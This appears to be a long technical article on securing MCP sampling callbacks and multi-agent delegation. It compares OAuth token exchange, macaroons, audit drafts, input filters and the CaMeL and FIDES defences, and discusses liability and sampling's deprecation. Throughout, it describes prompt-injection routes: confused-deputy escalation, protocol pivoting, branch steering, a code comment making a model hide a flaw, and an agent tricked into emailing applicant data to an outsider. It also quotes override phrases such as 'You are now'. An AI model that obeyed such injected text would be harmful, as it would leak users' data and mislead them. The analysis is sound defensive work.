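OAuth, a widely used standard for giving one program limited access to another, offers an alternative to forwarding. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, describe how a program can trade a token it has received for one that works elsewhere. The document is RFC 8693, an internet standards document from January 2020. In the example, the exchange would go like this:

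1. The summariser sends the developer's token to an authorisation server, the service that issues tokens. It can add a second token that identifies itself.
2. It names the code-storage service as the target and lists the permissions it wants.
3. The authorisation server checks the tokens and its own policy, then issues a new token for that target.

The new token can take two forms. With impersonation, it names only the developer, so the code-storage service can't distinguish the summariser from the developer. With delegation, it names the developer as the subject and the summariser as the actor, in an entry called the "act" claim.

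Act claims can be nested to record a whole chain. The code-storage service might receive a token with this content:

- subject: the developer
- current actor: the summariser
- previous actor: the documentation agent
- first actor: the host

Delegation leaves a much better record, but the list of earlier actors gives less protection than it seems to. Under the standard, the code-storage service must base its decision on the token's main entries and the current actor. Earlier actors are "informational only", so if the service's operator distrusts the documentation agent, the service can't refuse the request because that agent is on the list. The authorisation server would have to refuse the exchange instead.

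When one token is exchanged for another, the authorisation server decides whether the new token carries narrower permissions. The old token normally stays valid, and cancelling it doesn't automatically cancel the new one.

### A permission narrowed twice

Macaroons, a type of credential that Google researchers described in 2014, let any holder add restrictions but not remove them. They use HMAC, which can also seal a request state.

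Suppose that at 14:00 the code-storage service gives the host a macaroon that permits reading the billing project for ten minutes. Call these terms *r*, and the service's secret key *K*. The host adds a restriction *c*₁ before passing the macaroon to the documentation agent, which adds *c*₂ before passing it to the summariser. In simplified form, the codes are:

*s*₀ = HMAC(*K*, *r*)

*s*₁ = HMAC(*s*₀, *c*₁)

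*s*₂ = HMAC(*s*₁, *c*₂)

| Holder | Restriction added for this holder | What the holder can do |
|---|---|---|
| Host | None | Read the billing project until 14:10 |
| Documentation agent | *c*₁: only the "invoices" folder, until 14:05 | Read that folder until 14:05 |
| Summariser | *c*₂: only the file tax.py, until 14:02 | Read that file until 14:02 |

The summariser receives *r*, *c*₁, *c*₂ and the last code, *s*₂. To remove *c*₂ it would need *s*₁, which it can't work out from *s*₂. It could add a restriction that reads "until 15:00", but the 14:02 limit would still apply. The code-storage service starts from *K*, recomputes all three codes and checks the request against every restriction. Neither agent had to contact an authorisation server to narrow the permission.

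Suppose the summariser runs its own model, which makes it the last agent in the chain, and an attacker has taken it over. The attacker can't use this macaroon to change a file, open another one or read anything after 14:02, but several attacks are still possible.

An attacker who already controls the summariser can copy tax.py in less than a second and keep it, so cutting the limit from ten minutes to two makes no difference. The shorter limit helps mainly if the macaroon leaks later, for instance through a log. Until 14:02 the attacker can also give the macaroon to somebody else, because a basic macaroon works for anyone who has a copy. A credential that works only if its holder proves it has a particular secret key would prevent this, though an attacker who controls the summariser may be able to use that key as well.

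The macaroon also limits only the access it grants. If the summariser has its own network connection or permanent access to other customers' files, the attacker gets those too.

The most serious remaining attack targets an agent higher in the delegation chain. The summariser could return a summary that ends "rates.py is needed to complete this". The documentation agent is still allowed to read the whole folder until 14:05, so it could create a new macaroon for rates.py and send it to the attacker. It would then be a confused deputy, even though every credential was valid and every restriction held. The attacker could also use "auth required" to request a wider permission from the developer.

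In *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems*, Syed (2026) calls movement between agent protocols "Protocol Pivoting". In Syed's outline, an injected instruction makes an agent use an MCP tool and then delegate through A2A to a second agent. The second agent inherits the first one's trust and deals with an outside service under its identity. Syed doesn't report a demonstration of the attack. Narrowed credentials would weaken it, because the second agent would inherit only part of the first one's authority.

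Under the July 2026 revision of MCP, a client that needs more permissions during a task keeps those it has already requested, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. This prevents the agent from losing access partway through a long task. But the client's permissions tend to grow as it works, so the host has to narrow them deliberately before it delegates.

### Drafts for AI agents

Several proposals from 2026 try to adapt OAuth to chains of agents. They are Internet-Drafts, the working documents of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many internet standards. Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft, and those below come from individual authors, not from an IETF working group. They show what engineers are considering, but no one is required to follow them.

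The draft *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adds a signed record for every handover to address two gaps in the act claim. The claim lists the actors but not the limits that applied at each handover, and the authorisation server writes it without signed confirmation from the delegating agent. Under the draft, permissions must stay the same or become narrower at each handover, and the delegating agent can add its own signature. The authorisation server can also pause the exchange to ask the user, for example when an agent delegates to a new agent for the first time.

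The second signature would make it harder for an agent's operator to deny a handover later, but it wouldn't show that the handover was a good idea. If an injected instruction causes the documentation agent to delegate, the agent's signature is still valid.

In the draft *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026) combine existing standards rather than propose a new protocol. The group includes engineers from OpenAI, Amazon's cloud business and the identity company Okta. The draft gives each agent its own identity and short-lived credentials, and forbids exposing those credentials to the model, so that prompt injection can't extract them. It also advises against using fixed API keys to identify agents, because a key works for anyone who holds it and doesn't convey the agent's identity.

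Other work covers parts of the same problem. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, proposes a consistent way to describe actors across token types. Prasad (2026) works on actor chains that a service can verify. Kumar (2026) combines human consent with permissions that shrink at each exchange. Xue (2026), in *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework*, adds evidence of the user's consent.

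| Draft | Date | Expiry of this version |
|---|---|---|
| McGuinness | April 2026 | 1 November 2026 |
| Liu and colleagues | June 2026 | 8 December 2026 |
| Prasad | June 2026 | 17 December 2026 |
| Kasselman and colleagues | July 2026 | 7 January 2027 |
| Xue | July 2026 | 7 January 2027 |
| Kumar | August 2026 | 3 March 2027 |

Drafts expire after six months unless updated, so an expiry date doesn't mean the IETF has rejected the idea. The overlap between drafts is a bigger concern, because if two companies adopt different formats for the same delegation chain, neither can check the other's records without extra work.

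### What a record needs

These credentials govern access to files and tools. They don't identify who wrote a prompt. With sampling, the provider's log may show only the developer's account. The server's log contains its own prompt and the completion, but not whether anybody approved them. Only the host can record the whole exchange, and it would need at least these entries:

| Entry | Example | What it distinguishes |
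|---|---|---|
| Origin label | The summariser, with its address and version | The server's text from the developer's |
| Originating call | "Summarise tax.py", which the host's model chose | A request that the developer made from one that the model made |
| Prompt | The server's text, and the version the host sent | The server's instructions from the host's changes |
| Model | The model's name and its completion | A faulty completion from a summary that the server altered afterwards |
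| Approval | A general approval of this server on 3 November | A person who could read this prompt from one who approved the server weeks earlier |
| Trace identifier | One value that every party records | This task from others at the same time |

The host can write the origin label itself, as in AttestMCP. Both the prompt the server sent and the prompt the host passed to the model are needed, because the host may have changed the text. If the server asked the model to list security flaws and the host removed that line, the server's operator has a good defence.

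A trace identifier links records that different companies keep. MCP's request IDs change with every call, and an A2A task ID belongs to the agent that created it, so neither can link these records. Delegation makes the link more important because when the documentation agent calls the summariser, the developer's host isn't involved and has no record of the call. Ghumare notes that developers currently monitor the A2A and MCP parts of such a request separately.

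Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, propose a common system for this. It is also an individual draft, and the May version expired on 19 November. Each participant keeps its own records, of which there are four types:

- interactions, such as prompts, answers and approvals
- actions, such as a call to a calendar service
- delegations from one agent to another
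- changes in permission, including approval, expiry and revocation

Every record includes the trace identifier and a reference to the previous event. In one example, an agent creates a calendar entry for a user. The record names the agent as the actor and the user as the person it acted for, and lists the permission in force at the time.

Sampling doesn't fit this format perfectly, because a record that names the host as the actor and the developer as the person it acted for still leaves out who wrote the prompt. A host could add an entry for the prompt's author, but none of the draft's example records has a field for it.

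Detailed records create a privacy problem, since prompts may contain personal or confidential information. Kuehlewind and Birkholz suggest registering only a digest of the conversation and keeping the text somewhere more secure. The digest can later show that the text hasn't been changed, but only if someone has kept the text. A shared trace identifier also lets companies connect a user's activity across services. An agent at a company's boundary could replace the chain with a random identifier and keep the key to it private.

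### What logs cannot prove

A record of an approval can't show that a person read the prompt, or even that a person rather than a program approved it.

Investigators also cannot establish from a log why the model wrote what it did. Suppose the summary omits a security flaw, and the log includes a comment from tax.py with an instruction to ignore the part of the file containing the flaw. The comment is a likely cause, but the model might have missed the flaw anyway. Investigators could run the prompt again with and without the comment, many times if the output varies. They could then estimate how much the comment changes the probability of the omission, but they still would not know whether it caused the omission in that particular summary.

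Records can also be false from the start. Kuehlewind and Birkholz recommend an independent service that stores the records, because other parties have little reason to believe an agent's account of itself. A public log that nobody can rewrite would show that a record existed at a certain time, but not that it was accurate. The draft acknowledges that its design can't deal with a service that refuses to record what it did, or with operators who all collude.

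Even a complete host log also misses anything the server does over its own network connection.

### Who answers for the result

The summariser could cause two kinds of harm. Its operator could use sampling to draft scam emails, leading the provider to suspend the developer's account. Even with an honest operator, the summariser could miss a security flaw, and a customer could lose money after the developer ships the code.

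The case against the user starts with the provider's terms of use. OpenAI's, for example, have made users responsible for all activity under their accounts. Such a clause probably lets the provider suspend the account over the scam emails, but it covers only the relationship between the provider and the account holder, so the developer could still seek compensation from the server's operator. The developer also chose the server and may have approved the request, but the moral case against them is weak if the host never displayed the prompt. They bear more responsibility for the missed flaw, since a professional who ships code normally has a duty to check it and can't rely on a summary alone.

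The server's operator is the obvious party to blame for the scam emails, because it wrote the prompt and collected the results. But finding the operator is difficult because it may be anonymous or in another country, or may have been hacked. An honest operator can't choose the final model or be sure that its instructions reached the model, so it can fairly argue that it shouldn't be solely responsible for a bad completion. That argument fails if the completion was correct and the server's own code introduced the mistake.

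The host maker didn't write the prompt, but it had the best chance to stop it. Its software could identify the server making the request, show the prompt to the developer and refuse to run it. This is a good reason to hold the maker responsible when the host runs server prompts without review or limits. Following a protocol's minimum rules doesn't prove that a product is safe, so the maker could still be responsible even though MCP only recommends these protections. Many hosts are free software from volunteers, but a company that sells a host can afford more safeguards than they can.

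No court seems to have decided who is responsible for a prompt that a tool's server generated and a user paid for. The closest well-known case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). A chatbot on the airline's website gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares, and the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and ordered the airline to pay compensation. The decision supports holding a business responsible for an AI system it offers to its own customers, but it came from a small-claims tribunal and involved no outside server.

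The European Union's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It could apply to a defective commercial host or server. But it lets individuals claim compensation for injury, damaged property and lost data, excluding data used for professional purposes. The customer's financial loss from the developer's code would probably fall outside it, leaving the parties to rely on contracts and ordinary negligence law.

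MCP and A2A specify how programs exchange requests and permissions, but not who is liable when a permitted request causes harm. Companies can settle some of it by contract, for instance by having the documentation agent's operator accept responsibility for the tools it chooses. A developer who installs a free summariser usually has no such agreement.

Although its model wrote the scam emails, the provider has a reasonable defence as long as it sees only the developer's account, because it had no way to know that the request came from a server. If hosts passed on the origin label, the provider could notice when the same server was behind abuse on many accounts, and block that server instead of suspending the people who used it. The label would also make it harder for the provider to argue that it hadn't known where the requests came from.

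## Limiting what a callback can see and do

A host can try to recognise dangerous text in a callback, or it can restrict what the model can access while handling the callback. Restrictions are stronger because they still work when the model follows an attacker's instructions.

### Scanning for suspicious text

The weakest control is a filter that scans the server's prompt before the model runs and the completion afterwards. Unit 42 recommends checking prompts for phrases such as "You are now", invisible characters and encoded text, and checking completions for instructions about future requests. *Prompt Injection via Contextual Payloads*, from OWASP, a non-profit that catalogues software security risks, also suggests checking against lists of dangerous verbs and tool names. Other filters are small models trained on known attacks.

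Filters can stop unsophisticated attacks with little overhead, but they do badly against attackers who adapt. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) tested four filters with an automated attacker that revised its text after each attempt. It succeeded more than 90% of the time against three and 71% against the fourth. The attacker could see each filter's confidence score, which a server normally couldn't, but human contestants also produced hundreds of successful attacks. Many of the successful texts looked like ordinary office instructions, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also block a lot of harmless text.

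The model may resist some attacks that get past the filter. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), the most robust model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker had 150 queries, but only 66% at the largest query budget.

Sampling makes filtering even harder because prompt injection filters usually look for instructions in material that should contain only data, whereas a sampling request is supposed to contain instructions. For example, the request "List any passwords in this file" could come from an attacker or from an honest tool that checks code for exposed passwords.

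Ordinary tools have a milder version of this problem, because some third-party instructions are useful, such as a checkout page's request to log in. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) included helpful instructions in all 60 of its test tasks. Two of the filters tested couldn't distinguish these from attacks, and agents using those filters completed almost no tasks.

### A fresh context without tools

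A host can run the server's prompt in a new context, without the developer's conversation, the host's own system prompt or any saved notes, so the completion can't reveal them. Browsers do much the same when they give each web page its own session with the model. The resulting summary is more generic, since the model has no information about what the developer is working on.

The host can also withhold tools, so that the model can only write text. This limits what a prompt injection can do. Microsoft's *information flow control moving toward secure autonomous agents* gives the rule of thumb that an attacker with a prompt injection can make an agent do anything it could do for its user. The host excludes the server's tools by not declaring support for tools in sampling, and it excludes its own by not offering them to the model during the callback.

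Hosts that allow no tools inconvenience some honest servers. Chafik noted that servers often force a tool request just to get data in a fixed format, and this workaround fails without tools.

### Fixing the format and containing the answer

The host can enforce a fixed format itself through constrained decoding, which lets the model choose only tokens that fit the format. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit and a choice among eight options carries three, so these answers leave little room for stolen data or a hidden instruction.

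However, a server can still extract a secret by combining short answers from many calls. If the context contained a 128-bit key, a server that got three yes-or-no answers per call could extract it in 43 calls. A fixed format also gives little protection when the answer is a summary, because a free-text field can contain an instruction.

After the answer leaves the callback, a host can put markers around the server's text and tell the main model to treat it as data, but this relies on the model following that instruction. Nasr and colleagues tested one such method, spotlighting, and found that fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but adaptive ones more than 95% of the time.

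Servers can't reliably add the markers themselves. *Where Does MCP Security End?* (2026) describes a server-side attempt that failed because the MCP specification has no way to carry or recognise such markers.

Keeping the answer out of the main model's context is safer. The host can store the server's result, show it to the developer under the server's name and give the model only a reference, such as "summary_1". The model can pass this reference to another tool without reading the text. This approach would have stopped Unit 42's pirate attack, but it would also have prevented the assistant from discussing the summary with the developer.

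### CaMeL: planning before reading

An agent often has to read untrusted text and then act, so the host can't simply remove its tools. CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), published in 2025 by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind, addresses this case.

CaMeL uses two models. The planner reads the user's request but never sees untrusted data, while a quarantined model reads the data but has no tools. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, give an example in which an agent has to tell Bob about a meeting:

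1. The planner writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program reads a channel's messages, finds Bob's email address and sends Bob "Meeting at 3pm".
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, starts the program and reads the messages.
3. The quarantined model extracts an address from them.
4. The interpreter stores the address with tags that record where it came from and who may read it.
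5. Before sending the message, the interpreter runs a policy function that checks the tool, its inputs and their tags.

An instruction hidden in the messages can't add a step, because the planner has already written the program. It could still make the quarantined model return an attacker's address instead of Bob's. The tags guard against this by letting a policy block any recipient that came from an untrusted source.

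The usual test for such systems is AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks involving office work, travel, banking and Slack messages. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL completed 77% of tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and that no injection within CaMeL's threat model succeeded. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many tokens as the undefended agent. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) gives a completion rate of 67%, perhaps from an earlier version of the evaluation.

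A drop of only seven percentage points is probably too optimistic for complicated work. Li and colleagues point out that only six of AgentDojo's tasks require the agent to change its plan after reading something. Every task in their own benchmark requires this, and CaMeL's completion rate fell sharply there. A summary needs only a simple plan, but an agent tracking down a bug can't know its later steps in advance.

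An attacker also keeps some influence over a fixed plan. If the plan has branches, false data can steer the agent into the one the attacker prefers. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) calls this branch steering. Tallam and Miller note that how many times a loop runs can reveal a secret number, even if that number never leaves the system.

CaMeLoT extends CaMeL by checking the whole plan before it runs. For example, a security team might require approval before an agent disconnects a computer from the network. CaMeL would detect a missing approval only when it reached that step, after using tokens on the earlier steps. CaMeLoT rejects the plan at the start and shows the planner which sequence of steps breaks the rule, so the planner can try to repair it.

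### FIDES: labels on every value

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) presents FIDES, which also keeps untrusted data away from the planner. FIDES lets the planner choose one step at a time instead of writing a whole program in advance.

Every piece of data has a label that records whether it is trusted and who may read it. When the system combines two pieces, the result is untrusted if either piece is. Its permitted readers are those who may read both:

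*R*(*x* + *y*) = *R*(*x*) ∩ *R*(*y*)

If Ana, Ben and Cleo may read one document, and Ben, Cleo and Dev may read another, only Ben and Cleo may read a summary of both.

When a tool returns untrusted data, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to another tool or have a quarantined model extract information from it. The planner can also read the variable's contents, but its context then becomes untrusted.

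Before each tool call, ordinary software checks the labels. One rule allows a consequential action, such as a bank transfer, only if the decision to take it came from a trusted context. Another allows data to leave only if every recipient is permitted to read it.

In tests with OpenAI's GPT-4o, 152 injections succeeded against a basic agent and 21 against FIDES without the checks, because the planner could still open untrusted variables. With the checks, none succeeded. The next table shows the percentage of tasks completed when nobody was attacking:

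| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Basic, with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Costa and colleagues emphasise that FIDES completed 8 percentage points more on average than the basic agent did under the same checks. But FIDES with checks averaged 50% across the four areas, 34 points below the basic agent's 84% without checks.

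Some of the loss was intentional, because many of the banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the rules are supposed to prevent. With OpenAI's o1, a better model, FIDES's lead over the basic agent under the same checks rose to 16 points.

Microsoft added FIDES to Agent Framework, its software for building agents, as an experimental feature in May 2026. According to Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), any tool without a label counts as trusted. If a developer forgot to label the summariser, FIDES would trust its text as much as the user's. Once untrusted text enters the main context, the rest of the run counts as untrusted unless the developer removes that text. Newer systems are designed to be more precise. Agent-Sentry, one of several in the survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), tracks whether untrusted sources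 influenced the sensitive inputs to a tool.

Narisetty and colleagues warn that the security results for CaMeL and FIDES come from fixed sets of attacks, the kind of test that once made text filters look strong. They ran a small adaptive test on Progent, a related system that checks each tool call against written rules. Progent cut the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack designed specifically against Progent succeeded 2.6% of the time. These results are encouraging, but the test used one attack template and a small model.

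### Applying these designs to a callback

CaMeL and FIDES were not designed for callbacks. Both rely on the user's message being trustworthy and on a tool's text arriving as a tool result, but in sampling, the server's text can arrive as a user message. If a host gave that message to CaMeL in the usual way, the planner would write a program to carry out the server's instructions.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) demonstrates a very similar failure with three agents, each protected by CaMeL. The user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to Julie on Slack, but the applicant database contained a hidden instruction. Two of the agents safely handled the database's contents as data. The coordinating agent then included the summary in its message to a third agent, which treated the whole message as its user's request and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

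One proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives each message between agents separate fields for instructions and data. Its interpreter refuses any instruction that depends on a tool's output. On average across five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0% with multi-CaMeL. The two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, already resisted nearly all of these fixed attacks without CaMeL, so the test provides little evidence of how well either version would protect them from a more capable attacker.

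On a separate benchmark, AssetOpsBench, running CaMeL on each agent lowered the task completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, or 13.4 for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for those two models.

A host that applied CaMeL to sampling would therefore have to treat the server's entire request as data, including any messages in the user role. The planner would write its program from the developer's request alone, for example "summarise tax.py and show the result". When the summariser requested a completion, the interpreter would send the prompt to the quarantined model and tag the answer with the summariser as its source.

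FIDES would need an additional check for sampling. It applies its rules before tool calls and treats running the model as harmless, but sampling sends the completion to an outside server. The host has to check that this server is allowed to read the completion before the client repeats its call, and a development kit may repeat that call automatically.

Suppose the prompt contains tax.py, which the developer and the summariser may read, and an email that only the developer and Alice may read. The completion's permitted readers are:

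{developer, summariser} ∩ {developer, Alice} = {developer}

The host must withhold the completion from the summariser, even if the completion contains nothing from the email. This rule will sometimes block a harmless answer, but it doesn't depend on the model detecting an attack.

### A host policy for the summariser

A tool with one narrow job doesn't need all of this machinery. When the developer asks for a summary of tax.py, the host could apply five rules:

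- It gives the server only the text of tax.py and adds nothing to the server's prompt.
- It offers the model no tools.
- It limits each completion to 500 output tokens.
- It allows three sampling requests per originating call.
- It displays the result as the summariser's output and gives the main model only a reference to it.

The host has to count requests rather than rounds, because a server can put several requests in one reply. Three completions can then contain at most 1,500 output tokens, which cost $0.06 at Claude Fable 5.2's prices.

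But the rules don't limit input, and three prompts of 200,000 tokens would cost another $4.80. The policy therefore needs an input limit too. If tax.py has 6,000 tokens, a limit of 7,000 per prompt leaves room for instructions and keeps the total below $0.23 per call.

| Route of harm | What the policy does | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| The server misuses the account | Limits it to 1,500 output tokens per call | Enough text for several scam emails |
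| The completion leaks private data | Keeps everything private except tax.py out of the prompt | The server already has tax.py |
| The server's text takes over the conversation | Hides the text from the main model | The developer may follow bad advice in it |
| The model uses tools for the server | Offers no tools | A server on the developer's machine may be able to act by itself |
| The server runs up the bill | Limits each call to about $0.23 with the input limit | Many calls can still add up |

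A strict template, which Unit 42 also recommends, could reduce misuse of the account. The host would accept only a fixed instruction to summarise, followed by the text of tax.py. A template like this suits a tool with one task but not a server like Council of Mine, which needs different prompts for its nine characters.

The reference protects the conversation only until the developer asks the agent to fix the problems listed in the summary, because the agent then has to read the server's text. From that point, the host should follow FIDES's rule and treat the context as untrusted, so the agent needs the developer's approval before it changes a file.

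The policy can't prevent disclosure of tax.py itself. If the summariser runs on a remote server, its operator receives the file before the first callback. The host could remove recognisable passwords and keys before sending it, but the rest of the code may be confidential too. A safer choice is a summariser that runs on the developer's machine with access to only that file and no network connection.

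A false summary is harder to prevent. The server could tell the model to leave out a security flaw, or rewrite the completion afterwards. The host can detect a rewrite by comparing the completion with the server's final result, and a developer who reads the prompt might notice a suspicious instruction. But even if the server isn't malicious, a comment in tax.py could lead the model to omit the flaw.

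CaMeL and FIDES don't solve this either. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that an email could make the quarantined model produce an empty summary. FIDES would correctly label that summary untrusted, but the label wouldn't show whether anything was missing. A developer who needs to know whether tax.py is secure still has to check the code.

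## Alternatives to using the user's model

A host can contain many of the risks of sampling, but few host makers implemented it, and MCP's maintainers have decided to retire it. *Deprecate Roots, Sampling, and Logging* (Van Gent, 2026; SEP-2577) proposed this on 14 April, and the deprecation took effect with the 28 July revision. The proposal also covers logging and roots, a feature that lets a client tell servers which folders to work in.

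### The case for retiring sampling

Van Gent's main argument is that few clients support sampling, although it has been part of MCP since November 2024. A client that supports it properly needs approval screens, a way to choose models, security checks and, since November 2025, tool loops. Servers that need a model can call a provider directly, with full control over which model they use. Van Gent lists better security as a benefit of the change rather than the reason for it.

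Azzam (2025), in *The Lowest Common Denominator Trap*, found almost no support for sampling outside Visual Studio Code's Copilot and Amp. This low adoption was partly self-reinforcing. Dumbris (2026), in *MCP Is Deprecating Sampling, Roots, and Logging*, explains that host makers didn't build sampling because they saw few servers using it, while server authors didn't rely on it because they saw few hosts supporting it. Counting clients also gives Visual Studio Code the same weight as a hobby project. The maintainers had no better measure because the project has no shared usage data, as Model Context Protocol's policy on retiring features acknowledges.

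The timing weakens the argument further. Roth and colleagues had blamed open streams for keeping sampling off many remote servers. The July revision replaced those streams with repeated calls but also deprecated sampling, so nobody found out whether adoption would have improved. It might not have, since approval screens and tool loops would have been just as hard to build.

Van Gent also considered turning sampling into an optional extension. Software must treat an extension as absent unless the other side declares it, and Van Gent thought adding this logic to existing development kits would cause too many errors. According to Model Context Protocol's release announcement, the maintainers did move another feature, Tasks, from the core to an extension in the same revision. But Tasks was still experimental, so there was less reason to keep it stable.

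### When sampling could disappear

Sampling can be removed no earlier than the first revision released on or after 28 July 2027, according to Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated Features* (2026). The core maintainers will decide whether to remove it when they prepare a revision, and they can leave it deprecated for much longer. When Model Context Protocol (2026) announced the release candidate in May, it expected removal to need a separate proposal. The final policy requires a proposal to change the timetable or restore the feature, but not to remove it on schedule.

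The policy also allows removal after as little as ninety days if a feature has a vulnerability with a published advisory or documented attacks that can't be fixed without removing the feature. The maintainers haven't used this rule for sampling, which suggests they think hosts can manage its risks for now.

Existing software may keep sampling for longer, because removing a feature from a new revision doesn't change the older ones. Van Gent expected each revision to have a year of support, so a revision published in June 2027 would keep sampling in use until June 2028. The final policy left this support period undecided. If a kit supports only the latest revision, a developer who rarely updates could miss the warnings and discover the change only when a server stops working. Independent kits also set their own schedules. mcpkit will keep sampling throughout version 0.3 and drop it in 0.4,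 according to its *SEP-2577 Deprecations*.

Until then, whether a request works depends on how the server sends it. Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated features*, from the Python kit's documentation, explains that the old direct request still works on connections that use the November 2025 revision or earlier. On a July 2026 connection, it produces a warning and then an error. According to Model Context Protocol's *Sampling and roots*, the kit's newer form works on both kinds of connection if the client supports sampling, because the kit picks the delivery method.

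### What server authors lose

The server discord-mcp, which connects agents to the chat service Discord, has five tools that depend on sampling. They summarise a channel, judge its mood, extract topics, flag threats and draft replies. An operator needs only a Discord token to use them. According to the discord-mcp documentation, if the server called a model provider itself, the operator would have to manage extra keys, track costs and pay for another model despite already having one.

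Deprecation makes server developers responsible for the API key, the contract with a provider and the bill, according to *MCP 2026-07-28* (2026), by the company noze. According to Model Context Protocol's guide for the TypeScript kit, developers need to change only one line of their code. That may be true, but a volunteer who publishes a free summariser would have to pay for everybody's summaries or ask each user for a key.

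Some people who liked sampling still support the decision. A writer for the Agentic AI Foundation, which now hosts MCP, calls sampling a favourite feature but welcomes a protocol with fewer responsibilities. Park (2026), in *Introducing MCP 7-28 for AI Application Developers*, argues that sampling left it unclear whether the server or the host was responsible for choosing the model, getting approval, controlling costs and defending against prompt injection. Vaz promotes sampling in the talk *Beyond Tools and Resources* but lists slow approvals, unpredictable models and inconsistent handling of refusals among its problems.

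### The server uses its own key

Suppose the summariser is a commercial service that sends tax.py to a model provider under its operator's account and returns the summary. The operator pays for the model, so a hostile operator can no longer charge its prompts to the developer. But a dishonest customer could now call the summariser thousands of times at the operator's expense, so the operator needs to limit each customer's usage.

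The developer can no longer see the prompt. The host can't tell which provider received the file, how long that provider keeps it or whether the summariser called a model at all. An employer that permits only one provider can't enforce its rule on the server's side. Park advises authors to disclose in the tool's description and operating policy that their servers use a model. An honest operator might well do that, but the host can't check.

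A free server that runs on the developer's own machine can't include its author's secret key, because the program is public and anyone could copy the key. In practice, the developer puts a personal provider key in the server's settings. A hostile server can copy that key and use it from anywhere, without any request passing through the host. For this kind of server, the recommended replacement for sampling can give an attacker more access than sampling did.

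Giving a local summariser an API key also rules out running it without a network connection, a useful safeguard that sampling allows because the host contacts the model. The host could block every address except the provider's, but a hostile server could still send tax.py to the attacker's own account at that provider.

### The user grants a limited key

The danger of a copied key is smaller if the key has a spending cap. OpenRouter, a company that sells access to many providers' models through one account, has a sign-in process that gives an outside program such a key. The summariser could use it like this:

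1. The summariser creates a random secret and sends the developer to OpenRouter's website with a digest of that secret.
2. The developer signs in, approves the request and can set a credit limit.
3. OpenRouter sends the browser back to the summariser with a temporary code.
4. The summariser exchanges the code and the original secret for a key. Somebody who intercepted only the code couldn't do this.
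5. The summariser calls models with the key, and OpenRouter deducts the cost from the developer's credits.

Hugging Face has a similar permission that lets an outside program run models on a user's behalf. With some providers, a developer can also set this up by hand. For example, they can create a separate Anthropic workspace with its own spending limit and give the summariser a key from that workspace.

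At Claude Fable 5.2's prices, a summary with 7,000 input tokens and 300 output tokens costs about $0.07, so a $5 cap would cover roughly 70 summaries. A hostile server could instead use the $5 to generate up to 125,000 tokens of scam emails. The cap limits the developer's financial loss, but the provider could still suspend the account over the emails. If the cap resets monthly, the server can spend another $5 each month.

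Unlike sampling, a separate key lets the provider distinguish the summariser's traffic from the developer's, and the developer can revoke that key without affecting anything else. But the host has no access to the prompts, and anyone who holds the key can use it. A developer with a flat subscription may also need a second account that charges by the token, because chat subscriptions generally don't include API use.

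### The tool returns material for the host's model

The server can also work without calling a model. If a client doesn't support sampling, discord-mcp returns the Discord messages, the prompt it would have sent and a description of the expected output, and the host's model writes the summary.

According to its documentation, this "always succeeds", which is doubtful because the server's instructions now arrive in a tool result, and developers train models not to follow instructions found there. A model that resists prompt injection well might ignore an honest server's request. Park's version avoids some of this difficulty because the server offers data and possible prompts, and the host or application decides when to run the model.

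The material also takes up space in the conversation. If tax.py has 6,000 tokens and stays there for ten more model runs, the model reads another 60,000 tokens, which cost $0.48 without caching and far less with it. A 300-token summary would add 3,000 tokens over the same runs, or about $0.02 without caching.

The server adds little for a single file, since many hosts can read the file directly. It is more useful when it finds or organises material that the host can't easily get. The arrangement suits Council of Mine poorly, because a model that played all nine characters in one answer would write each new opinion with the earlier ones in its context. The characters now give their opinions in separate completions.

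### The four arrangements compared

In this table, the summariser runs on the internet and the developer pays for the host's model by the token. If the final summary enters the conversation, the host's provider can see it in every case.

| | Sampling | Server's own key | Key granted by the user | Material for the host's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees the file | Server, host and the user's provider | Server and its provider | Server and the provider that issued the key | Server, host and the user's provider |
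| Who pays for the summary | User | Server operator, perhaps through a fee | User, up to the cap | User |
| Who can inspect the prompt, besides the provider | Server operator and host, and the user if the host shows it | Server operator | Server operator | Host, and the user if the host shows it |
| Whose account the provider sees | User's, usually with no sign of the server | Server operator's | User's, with a separate key for the server | User's |
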